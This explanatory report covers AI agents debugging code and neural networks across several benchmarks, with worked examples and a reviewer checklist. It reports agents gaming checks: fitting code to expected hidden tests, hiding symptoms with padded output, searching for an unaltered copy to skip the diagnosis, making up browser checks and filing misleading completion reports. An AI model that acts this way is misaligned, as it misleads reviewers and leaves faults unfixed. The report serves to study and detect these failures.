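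The agent under test receives the altered network, its current score and the score of "another network with the same architecture", which is really the original. Nobody tells the agent that anyone has altered the network. It has 25 minutes and 50 forward passes, each of which runs the network on up to 1,024 examples. It may edit weights directly but may not train the network. The result is the share of the lost performance that it restores on hidden examples:

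recovery = (repaired score − altered score) / (original score − altered score)

For example, if the original network scores 71%, the altered one 12% and the repaired one 49%, the recovery is (49 − 12)/(71 − 12), or 63%. Faro and colleagues count a problem as solved when the recovery is at least 75%.

| Model | Average recovery | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49% | 35% |
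| GPT-6 Astra | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 28% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16% | 5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 4% | 0% |

Most of the 19 models recovered between 10% and 38%. No model released before September 2026 solved more than one problem, but GPT-6.2 Astra, released on November 17, solved 30 or 31. Eleven problems remained unsolved.

Thirteen of the 19 models located the bugs in at least two thirds of their trials, where locating a bug meant editing an altered group of weights or naming an altered layer. This measure is generous because the bugs touched many layers. When GPT-6.2 Astra named a layer, it was an altered one 85% of the time, but a random layer of the same kind would have been right 60% of the time. The layers Claude Sonnet 5.5 named were altered 84% of the time, but it solved only 4% of the problems.

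The most common failure came after that, when agents made a correct edit, saw no improvement and undid it. When agents undid an edit to an altered part, the edit had shown no gain in 85% of cases. Faro and colleagues had designed the problems so that fixing any one bug alone would recover less than 20% of the loss.

Their example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. One bug mirrors the patterns that six units in the first layer respond to. Another connects the outputs of those six units to the wrong inputs of the second layer. If an agent fixes only the patterns, the outputs still go to the wrong inputs. If it fixes only the connections, the outputs go to the right inputs, but the units still respond to mirrored patterns. The following invented scores show what an agent would see in a network with two such bugs.

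| | Second bug present | Second bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First bug present | 12% | 15% |
| First bug fixed | 14% | 71% |

Either bug alone is enough to ruin the network, so fixing only one leaves the score low. An agent that fixes one bug, sees 14%, undoes the fix and tries the other will see 15% and conclude that neither matters. It has to keep the first fix while it tests the second. The invented training case was different, because removing either the new loader or the new number format would have restored the score.

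Trying every combination of suspected fixes soon becomes impractical, since ten fixes have 1,024 combinations. An agent can often avoid this by looking for evidence other than the final score. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both found the first bug in a text classifier. Claude Fable 5.2 dropped the fix because the score hadn't moved, while GPT-6.2 Astra kept it because the repaired layers now looked like the healthy ones, and went on to solve the problem. The two GPT-6.2 models kept about half of their correct edits that showed no gain, while most other models kept a quarter to a third.

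The stronger agents also measured small gains more precisely by running the network before and after an edit on the same examples. Suppose an edit corrects 25 answers out of 1,000 and spoils 5, for a gain of 2 percentage points. With separate sets of examples for the two measurements, the difference would have a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the gain would look like noise. With the same examples, only the 30 answers that changed contribute to the standard error, which falls to about 0.5 points. OpenAI's models proposed such checks most often. Careful measurement doesn't help much if the agent is testing the wrong repairs, though, and GPT-6 Luna recovered only 10% despite proposing these checks as often as any other model.

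A rising score can also mislead an agent. Qwen4 Max, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached 75% recovery on the examples they could see but almost never kept it on the hidden ones. Their edits fitted the visible examples without restoring what the network had learned. An investigator can catch this by setting some examples aside and using them only to judge the finished repair.

Six of the models tried to avoid the diagnosis by searching the machine for an unaltered copy of the network, but there wasn't one. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in 46% of its trials.

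More time helped a great deal. Faro and colleagues ran three models on nine of the problems, twice each, with three time limits.

| Model | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 2 hours | Trials solved in 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 11% | 25% | 83% | 12 of 18 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 28% | 50% | 65% | 8 of 18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14% | 27% | 58% | 7 of 18 |

However, the two-hour runs also raised the limit on forward passes from 50 to 1,000. The median trial used 93 passes for Gemini 4 Neon, about 116 for GPT-6.2 Sol and 303 for Claude Opus 5.5, so the old limit would probably have restricted some of these trials. In the 25-minute runs, the median trial had passes left over, which suggests that time was the tighter limit. Someone giving an agent a similar task should extend both the time and the pass limit.

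Agents don't always use all the time they have. In the main test, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped after a median of about 18 of its 25 minutes, despite instructions to keep working. Higher reasoning-effort settings had no consistent effect.

The 42 networks show that an unchanged score is weak evidence against a suspected cause when there may be more than one fault. The bug-planting agent deliberately made the bugs hide one another, which makes these problems harder in that respect than most real ones, so the results can't show how often agents discard a correct fix in ordinary work.

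### Agents that overturn their own findings

AutoExperiment, from June 2025, shows how much trouble agents had just getting an experiment to run. Kim and colleagues removed functions from the code of four published papers. The agent received the paper without its results, had to write the missing functions, and passed if its results came within 5% of those from the original code. With one function missing, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 36.5% of the time, and with two missing, it passed 9.6%. With five missing, most models almost never passed.

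The first attempt crashed in 69.4% of runs. In 29.1% of runs, agents repaired the code enough for it to execute, and in 18.6% they ended with correct code. They did better when they could choose each action after seeing the last result. With GPT-4o, agents passed 8.3% of the time when they followed a fixed sequence of steps and 35.3% when they chose their own. With o3-mini, the rates were 27.8% and 33.3%. Kim and colleagues think the chance to debug explains part of the difference.

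By November 2026, agents could get complicated training experiments to run and then question what the results meant. In *A-Train*, Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code about 20 hours to make a training program reach a set quality sooner. They did this in six settings with different models and hardware. In the four settings where the model and device stayed the same, the final programs were 3.77 to 14.1 times as fast as a tuned ordinary program on the main test with new data.

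In one setting, the agent repeatedly rejected a way of combining gradient calculations (which determine how to adjust the weights) because it assumed, without measuring, that the extra Python code would take too long. After many rounds without progress, it ran a controlled experiment. The experiment showed that the extra code added no delay, because it ran while the GPU was busy with other work, and that the change made training faster.

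In another setting, the agent found that the size of a numerical error was a poor predictor of the harm it did. A less precise way of calculating gradients produced large errors but barely affected the model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts, so the agent kept that method. A second shortcut had a total error of at most 0.25% but made the loss worse, because its small errors were all in the same direction and did not cancel out. The agent dropped that part of the change.

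The agents also investigated differences they could not explain. One part of a speech-recognition model took much longer to run than all its operations combined. The agent traced the extra time to how the operating system allocated memory, and changing this cut the running time by 45%. In another case, swapping the order of two calls revealed that a program the evaluator had already accepted was computing badly wrong gradients. The agent traced the fault to a caching bug in cuDNN, Nvidia's library for neural networks, and fixed it.

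The agents did not decide for themselves whether a change had worked. A separate program trained each new version on data the agent couldn't see and returned only a rough verdict. The version had to be faster, and its loss had to be no more than slightly worse than that of the reference. To check the loss, the evaluator calculated

*U* = (Σ*dᵢ* + *t*√*n* · *s*) / *W*

where *dᵢ* is the new version's loss on example *i* minus the average loss of several reference runs, *n* is the number of examples, *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, *W* is the number of tokens scored, and *t* is a constant that makes *U* a 95% upper bound. The version passed only if *U* was within the tolerance. A noisy comparison makes *U* larger, so a version could not pass just because the measurement was too imprecise to reveal any harm. The same rule suits a debugging agent that claims its fix has no side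 effects.

These agents revised their conclusions more readily than those in the study by Fei and colleagues, perhaps partly because they had an external evaluator. Fei and colleagues recommend a check that the agent does not control. The tasks and models also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect. Chen, Fan and colleagues also report only selected episodes, which don't show how often an agent kept a false belief to the end.

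METR's note on the small-model contest explains why such successes are hard to interpret. Contestants train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed quality on eight GPUs as fast as they can. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 77 successive records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of those records are credited to both a person and an AI agent.

Contamination is one problem. The contest's code and the research behind it are public, so an idea that looks like a model's own discovery may be one it learned in training. Starting from the latest record prevents an agent from copying a later one, but its idea may still come from a published paper. Bench the Weights is less exposed to contamination because the bugs were new, even though the networks were public.

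The record list also leaves out failures. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts came before each of the four records, how much computing those attempts used or how much a person guided the agent. Station's discovery of the ignored setting shows that an agent can find a bug that people had missed, but not how often agents find such bugs.

Small scale is the other limit. METR warns that what speeds up a model of this size may not matter for one with more than 100 billion parameters. Two of A-Train's programs had a similar problem under new conditions. One, developed on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory, crashed on a GPU with 32. The other ran at only 0.36 times the speed of the ordinary program on a type of model not used during the search. Also, few companies could afford to repeat one of the largest training runs four times to test a suspected cause.

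## Changing the code and checking the fix

In the invented training case, the engineer learned that the data loader was skipping documents with numbers such as 12_500, and that the data team planned to keep that format. She then had to correct the loader and show that the correction worked. An agent can write such a change in seconds, but it takes longer to find out whether the change removes the cause, only hides the symptom or breaks something else. Passing tests are weaker evidence than they seem.

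### From a failing test to a reviewed change

Suppose the faulty part of the loader looks like this:

```python
1  def looks_corrupted(text):
2      return re.search("[0-9][_#~][0-9]", text) is not None
3
4  def load(documents):
5      return [text for text in documents if not looks_corrupted(text)]
```

Line 2 searches for a digit, then one of three marks, then another digit. Line 5 drops every document that contains this pattern. The root cause is the underscore in the list of marks.

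Before changing the loader, the agent writes a regression test:

```python
def test_keeps_numbers_with_underscores():
    documents = ["The town has 12_500 people.",
                 "She paid 1_200 euros for it.",
                 "Add 40_000 and 2_500."]
    assert load(documents) == documents
```

The agent runs the test on the unchanged code, where it should fail because the loader returns an empty list instead of three documents. The agent has to read the failure message to confirm this, since the test could also fail for a reason unrelated to the fault, such as a misspelt name.

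The agent then makes the smallest change that removes the cause, in this case deleting the underscore from line 2. A small change is easier to review and less likely to break something else. But the change must also correct any copies of the check in the company's other programs, so the agent should search the codebase for them. The engineer also made the loader log what it skips. That helps the next investigator but doesn't repair the fault, so some teams would want it as a separate change.

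After the edit, the new test should pass. The agent then runs the project's other tests to see whether the edit broke anything. One of them should give the loader a corrupted number such as 12#500 and confirm the loader still skips it. If no such test exists, the agent should write one, because otherwise it could delete the whole check and still pass every test.

Next, the agent puts the underscore back, keeps the new test and runs it again. The test should fail. If it passes, something other than the edit made it pass, such as a newer version of a library. This check takes seconds for the loader, but for the arithmetic score it needs several training runs with the fix and several without it.

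Finally, the agent restores the fix and submits it for review. The pull request should state the cause, include the test's output before and after the change, and list any checks the agent could not run.

### Hiding the symptom

The engineer found the fault by counting documents: the new loader delivered 96,000 out of 100,000. An agent whose only instruction was to correct the count could write this:

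```python
def load(documents):
    kept = [text for text in documents if not looks_corrupted(text)]
    missing = len(documents) - len(kept)
    return kept + kept[:missing]
```

The loader now delivers 100,000 documents, but 4,000 of them are repeats, and it still drops every number with an underscore, so the arithmetic score would stay low. The next investigator would also have a harder time finding the fault, because the ten-minute comparison that exposed it would no longer show a difference in the document count.

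The table compares this change with the correct one and two other wrong ones.

| Change to the loader | Keeps the three test documents | Still skips 12#500 | Delivers 100,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the underscore from line 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fill the gap with repeats | No | Yes | Yes |
| Delete the check | Yes | No | Yes |
| Make an exception for the three test documents | Yes | Yes | No |

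Each wrong change passes two of the three checks. A real project may have thousands of tests, but few are likely to cover the fault under investigation, since a test that did would probably have caught it earlier.

### Why passing tests is weak evidence

In August 2025, METR measured the gap between passing tests and finishing the work. It gave 18 issues (reported bugs or requested features) from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for each issue. The agent passed all of the developers' tests for their own solutions 38% of the time (±19 percentage points).

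Reviewers then read the agent's work on 15 of the issues and found none of it ready to merge. Only four of the 15 solutions had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. Three of the four had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or similar errors, and one got the core function wrong. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make one of these four ready to merge.

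Four solutions are too few for reliable percentages, both projects have unusually high standards, and the model is long out of date. But tests of a program's behaviour can't detect missing documentation or missing tests, however good the model is.

A correct fix can also fail the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for dropping the benchmark. Each SWE-bench Verified problem comes with two sets of tests, which the agent doesn't see. One set fails on the original code and passes after a correct fix. The other passes before the fix and still passes afterward, unless the fix breaks something else.

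Experienced engineers audited 138 problems that an older OpenAI model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imports a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one description reported a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests checked fixes for three.

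The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI had picked, which were ones that a model often failed. That 59.4% is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark.

The other reason was contamination. An agent that remembers a fix can pass the tests without diagnosing the bug. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 produced the exact fix for one problem from a short piece of its description.

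OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some of them have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, whereas a review that relied mostly on agents did so in 4.1%. People should therefore be cautious when an agent tells them that a set of tests is thorough enough.

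These flaws apply to the SWE-bench Verified success rates reported by Shi and colleagues and by Xiang and colleagues. Their comparisons of one model with and without a tool are more reliable than the rates, because both runs used the same tests.

### What a maintainer would merge

Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark to estimate whether an agent's work would be accepted by maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes the first version, released in June. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They kept the instructions short, so the agent has to infer much of what is expected by reading the project's code and guidelines.

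The grading combines several kinds of check.

| Question | Check |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Run tests written for the task. If valid solutions can differ widely, a language model first adapts the tests to the agent's code |
| Does it damage anything else or break style rules? | Run the project's own commands, which must finish without error |
| Are the agent's tests meaningful? | Run them on the original code, where they must fail |
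| Does it change only what it needs to? | Limit the files and the number of lines it may change |
| Is the code well written? | A language model grades it against written criteria |

The maintainer marks some criteria as blockers, which are faults that would stop a merge. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Any other solution gets the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. The average score is therefore

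average score = share of solutions that pass every blocker × average score of those solutions

An average score of 49% doesn't mean maintainers would merge 49% of the solutions. If the solutions that passed every blocker scored 80% on average, 61% of all solutions passed.

The check on the agent's tests corresponds to the first step in the loader example and has the same weakness. A test that calls a function introduced by the fix will fail on the original code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test checks nothing useful, so a reviewer still has to find out why it failed.

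A solution can also behave correctly and still fail a blocker. One task asked agents to send every warning in a program through a new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The user sees the same text either way, but if a developer later changes where the function sends warnings, only the first line will go to the new destination. The project would not merge this, although it would do no immediate harm in an emergency repair.

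Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released on October 27, has larger tasks and 43% more blockers than version 1.1, and its model solutions change 67% more files. It also puts more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements the agent could infer from the instructions and the code. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent fixes both.

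| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 24.3% | 47.0% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the best and worst of these models was about 10 points on version 1.1 and is 28 points on version 2.0. Models that look similar on smaller tasks can therefore differ a great deal on larger ones with stricter requirements.

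Claude Fable 5.2 took the lead two weeks later. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) reports that it scored 49.1%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The comparison comes from Anthropic, and Gemini ran at medium reasoning effort while Fable ran at its second-highest setting. At its highest setting, Fable cost an average of $44.70 per task and scored lower. At a setting that cost $6.72 per task, it nearly matched the best score of Claude Opus 5.5, which cost $12.82 per task. Opus 5.5 costs half as much per token, so cost per task is the more useful comparison for someone paying for repairs.

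The 49.1% success rate is an imperfect measure of how well an agent debugs, because the tasks include new features and performance improvements as well as repairs. The standard for success may also be higher than the one projects apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks, the model solution differs from the change the project merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the merged versions.

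Cognition has a commercial interest in coding agents. It keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't check most of the criteria. The research group Epoch AI labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed" and *FrontierCode 1.1* "Not enough info" on its benchmark pages.

### Doubled output, stable reverts

Evidence from a working company looks more favourable. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

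A revert undoes a change that has already entered the shared code. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period, and a developer's own share did not rise after they started using AI. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to fix a bug in the same repository than to add a feature.

Even if half of an agent's work on FrontierCode were unfit to merge, reverts at the company would not necessarily increase. FrontierCode scores what an agent produces alone on difficult tasks, whereas the company's developers chose what to give the agent and could correct its work before submitting it. The share of pull requests that they merged also fell, from 91% to 85%.

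A stable revert rate is good evidence that there was no surge of changes that failed visibly soon after merging. It is much weaker evidence that the changes were correct, because a change is reverted only if someone notices a problem, traces it to the change and decides to undo it. In the invented training case, the loader's new check harmed three models, and none of the tests caught it. The engineer then corrected the check instead of reverting it, so the most damaging change of the week would not have raised the company's revert rate.

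A fix that hides a symptom is especially unlikely to lead to a revert, because it removes the sign that would have prompted one.

The revert rate can also fall while the number of reverts rises. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times theirs. If a developer used to make 100 pull requests, two of them reverts, the same developer would now make 180, including 2.8 reverts on average. The rate would fall from 2% to 1.6%, but the company would have 40% more reverts to deal with. Growth also lowers the rate because a revert this month may undo a change from an earlier month, when there were fewer pull requests.

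Bug fixes per developer rose even faster, to 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. They conclude that quality did not suddenly drop, but they don't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

Meanwhile, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. With fewer human reviews, people may have found fewer faults to revert, which makes the stable revert rate harder to interpret.

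The decline extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of it. By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on changes without signs of AI use.

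### Code fitted to the tests and false reports of completion

An agent can pass a bug's test without fixing the bug. OpenAI found a mild example in GPT-5.2's reasoning on a problem from Django, a framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description did not explicitly specify. The model recalled the parameter from Django's later release notes and decided to add it, reasoning that "Hidden tests will check new behavior." The result was harmless because the parameter was a real feature, but the model was writing code to pass the tests it expected as well as to solve the stated problem.

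In *Bench the Weights*, this kind of fitting produced the repairs that failed on hidden examples. An agent on an ordinary debugging task may be more likely to fit its repair to the tests, because it can usually read them and often edit them. It can add an exception for a test's inputs, change the expected answer, or mark the test to be skipped. FrontierCode and SWE-bench Verified hide the tests that decide the score, so their results can't show how often agents do this when they have access to the tests.

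False reports of completion include Codex's made-up browser checks and the flawed conclusions that agents left unrevised in the study by Fei and colleagues. A report can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. "All tests pass" may refer to one test file, to a run before the last edit, or to a run that skipped the failing test. "Fixed the underscore bug" may be true of only one of the two copies of the check. Cognition added its thoroughness criteria to catch solutions that address the request only superficially. None of this evidence shows how often false reports occur in everyday debugging.

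A reviewer can look for both problems with the following procedure, which requires the pull request, the log of tool calls and a clean copy of the project.

1. List what the task asked for before reading the agent's summary. Find the part of the change that does each item, and search for other places with the same fault.
2. Read the changes to test files and test settings first. Look for deleted or skipped tests, new expected answers, looser comparisons and longer time limits, and ask for a reason for each.
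3. Run the new tests on the old code. They should fail, and the message should describe the original symptom.
4. Search the new code for names and values that appear in the tests. Look also for code that behaves differently when a test is running.
5. Run the project's original tests against the change in the clean copy. If the agent changed a test for a good reason, run its version as well.
6. Try inputs that the agent has not seen. For the loader, a document containing 7_300 would expose an exception made for the three test documents.
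7. Find the command behind each claim that something works. Check that the agent ran it after its last edit, and read how many tests ran, failed and were skipped.
8. Undo the fix and confirm that the original fault returns.

Steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 are aimed mainly at code fitted to the tests, and steps 1 and 7 at false reports. A harness can run steps 3, 5 and 8 automatically for every pull request, which leaves the reviewer more time for the steps that need judgement.

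A team can also check that its tests reject wrong fixes and accept correct ones. When Lu and colleagues prepared FrontierCode, each task's author acted as a lazy or hostile programmer and tried to pass with a deliberately wrong solution. The author then wrote a correct solution that differed from the expected one, to see whether the grading would reject it. They also had Devin look for ways to cheat. For an important repair, a reviewer could give a second agent the regression test and ask for a wrong change that passes it. In the loader example, the agent could easily pass a test that only counted documents by filling the gap with repeats.

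## Asking the requester and other teams

The engineer in the invented training case could not choose a fix until the data team told her that the underscores in its numbers were deliberate. An agent in her place would have had to ask the team or guess.

An agent may need to consult people because the request is incomplete, because another team knows something that isn't in any file, or because a decision is someone else's to make. The reason determines whom the agent should ask and what it can do if nobody replies.

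| Reason to consult | In the invented case | Whom to ask | If nobody replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is incomplete | "Fix the drop in the score" may or may not include retraining Monday's model | The person who set the task | State an assumption and continue |
| Another team holds a fact | Whether the underscores are deliberate | The data team | Look for other evidence, or prepare both fixes |
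| The decision is not the agent's | Whether to rewrite the data team's documents | The data team | Leave the documents alone |

If the agent lacks only information, guessing correctly does no harm. But if the decision belongs to the data team, the agent needs the team's agreement, even when it is sure what the team would say and has the credentials to edit the documents.

To consult others well, an agent has to notice that it is missing information, find out who has it, ask a question that person can answer, keep working while it waits, and judge the reply before acting on it.

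### Noticing that something is missing

Most coding benchmarks give the agent a complete description, so an agent that guesses well scores the same as one that asks. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 software tasks and 150 tasks that involve answering a question by querying a database. In each task, annotators removed or blurred three to five essential details, or made the instructions contradict each other. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", without a definition of "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague for help, but the colleague supplies a detail only if the question is about it and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

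Many of the gaps become apparent only during the work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

Asking about everything is no solution, because each question takes up someone's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore measure both precision, the share of an agent's questions that concern a real gap, and recall, the share of the gaps it asks about. They combine the two as

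Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps. If an agent asks 50 questions and four of them each uncover a different gap, its precision is 8% and its recall is 80%, for a combined score of 14.5%. An agent that uncovers one gap with a single question and guesses the rest scores higher, at 33%, because its precision is 100% even though its recall is only 20%.

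In the April 2026 paper, four leading models solved 67% to 85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information, but 1% to 9% when they had to ask for missing details. OpenAI's models rarely asked. Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. On the database tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro's questions covered 59% of the missing details, but nearly two thirds of the questions were about something else.

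Newer models do far better. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page combines both kinds of task. In December 2026, it listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 38.3% and GPT-5.4 at 9.7%. The scores are unlabelled but are probably the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. An agent usually gets only one attempt at a debugging task someone hands it, so the scores may overstate how reliably it will ask. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may also have seen them in training.

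Developers can train this skill directly. Trinh and colleagues rewarded Qwen3 32B, an older open-weight model, for each question that identified a gap and for the share of gaps it found, and penalised it slightly for each question that did not identify one. The model then asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training only on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though they tested on only 30 tasks of each kind.

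### Asking a question the person can answer

Once the agent knows what information is missing, it has to find someone who has it. In the invented case, the history of the data team's export script would show who last changed it. That person is more likely to know about the underscores than whoever set the task. HiL-Bench can't measure how well an agent finds the right person to ask, because its one simulated colleague has every answer.

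A poor message to the data team might look like this:

> Hi, our arithmetic score has dropped, and we think it may be related to the data. Did you change anything recently? Could you look into it?

The data team changes things all the time, so they may not think a planned format change is worth mentioning. They could truthfully reply that nothing unusual has happened. To give a useful answer, they would have to repeat most of the engineer's investigation.

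A good message does that work for them:

> Did you mean to write numbers with an underscore, as in 12_500, in this week's documents, or did the export script add it by mistake? Our loader treats the underscore as a sign of corrupted text. In a sample of 100,000 documents it skipped 4,000, which lowered our arithmetic score from 70% to 64%. I've attached three of the skipped documents. If the format is deliberate, we'll change the loader. If it's a mistake, could you rewrite the documents? We won't edit them ourselves. The next training run starts on Monday, so a reply by Friday would help. If someone else looks after the export script, could you tell me who?

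Someone who knows the format can answer the opening question from memory in a few words. The attached documents let them check that they and the engineer mean the same thing. They can also see what will follow from either answer, which may prompt them to mention a third possibility.

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which missing information matters most to a coding agent and which questions people can answer. For each of the 500 problem reports in SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 noted which of six kinds of information the report contained, then wrote three shortened versions, each leaving out a different selection of that information. An agent running Seed OSS 36B, an open-weight model, attempted 700 of the shortened reports without asking any questions. It solved 23.7% of them, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

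They then used Shapley values, a method of dividing credit for a result among several factors, to estimate how much each kind of information contributed to success. The table compares these estimates with the questions asked by GPT-5 and Clariti, an 8-billion-parameter model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask questions.

| Kind of information | Share of estimated importance | Share of GPT-5's questions | Share of Clariti's questions |
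|---|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong, such as an error message | 34.0% | 10.2% | 26.4% |
| How to carry out the fix | 18.4% | 16.4% | 12.3% |
| Software versions and settings | 16.3% | 19.5% | 16.1% |
| Steps that reproduce the failure | 14.3% | 30.2% | 19.6% |
| What should happen instead | 10.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Outside sources, such as linked documents | 6.5% | 2.2% | 5.5% |

The uncertainty ranges for the importance estimates overlap, so the order is tentative. But it makes sense that error information comes first, because an error message often names the file or line where the program failed. An agent that can run the program may be able to get that message, and the steps that reproduce the failure, without asking anyone.

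Vijayvargiya and colleagues studied which questions people can answer by collecting the questions that GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano asked when given 500 shortened bug reports. They counted a question as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the person could copy or look up, such as an error report or a version number. Others asked for something small, such as a ten-line script that shows the fault, or for an action, such as running a test and sending the output. "What is the middleware execution order?" was unanswerable because it concerns the program's internals, which the person reporting a bug usually hasn't seen.

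Clariti learned first from examples, then from rewards for questions that sought new information, were specific to the report, could be answered from the full report, and concerned an important kind of information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested it on 250 shortened reports. Clariti asked all its questions at once, GPT-5 answered them from the full report, and the Seed agent then attempted the repair.

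| Who asked the questions | Problems solved | Questions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| Clariti | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| Nobody, but the agent had the full report | 41.6% | 0 |

Clariti and GPT-5 differed by only three solved problems, so Clariti's advantage is that it asked 41% fewer questions. When the researchers left out the reward for answerable questions, the agent solved 24.4%, hardly more than with no questions. Clariti also didn't ask questions when it had nothing useful to ask. For one fault in a plotting library, GPT-5 asked only unanswerable questions, and Clariti asked none. But Clariti was worse than GPT-5 at spotting gaps that only someone who understands the code would notice.

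A full report is an imperfect stand-in for a person, who may know much more than they wrote down or may have forgotten what they wrote. The agent also had to ask its questions before it started work, so the study can't show how well it would have asked about something it discovered while working.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent's guess is wrong with probability *p*, and a wrong guess costs *C* hours. Guessing then costs *p* × *C* hours on average. If the agent asks, it gets a usable answer with probability *q* and avoids that cost. Otherwise it has to guess anyway. Asking therefore saves *p* × *q* × *C* hours on average, and the agent should ask if

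*p* × *q* × *C* > cost of asking

In the invented case, an agent might guess that the underscores are deliberate. Suppose the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, and that undoing the wrong fix and retraining would take 10 hours. Asking would take 2.5 hours of the agent's time if it waits idle for the reply, and 0.5 hours if it works on something else in the meantime.

| *p* | *q* | *C* | Average saving | Cost of asking | Decision |
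|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 10 hours | 3.0 hours | 2.5 hours | Ask, for a net gain of 0.5 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 hours | 2.4 hours | 2.5 hours | Guess, because asking loses 0.1 hours |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 10 hours | 2.4 hours | 0.5 hours | Ask, for a net gain of 1.9 hours |

If a question has an 80% chance of getting a usable answer, an agent that sits idle while it waits should ask only if its guess has more than a 31% chance of being wrong. That threshold drops to about 6% if the agent keeps working. Working while waiting helps only if the work will be useful whatever the answer is. While it waits for the data team, for example, the agent can make the loader log what it skips, search for other copies of the faulty check, and list the other models that trained on incomplete data.

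The weak point of the rule is *p*, because the agent has to estimate how likely it is to be wrong. If it believes the chance is 5% when it is really 30%, it will calculate a saving of 0.4 hours and skip a half-hour question that would really save 2.4 hours on average. The OpenAI models that rarely asked in HiL-Bench failed this way, acting confidently on wrong beliefs. Before relying on a low estimate, the agent should name the evidence for its guess, and if it has none, treat the guess as doubtful.

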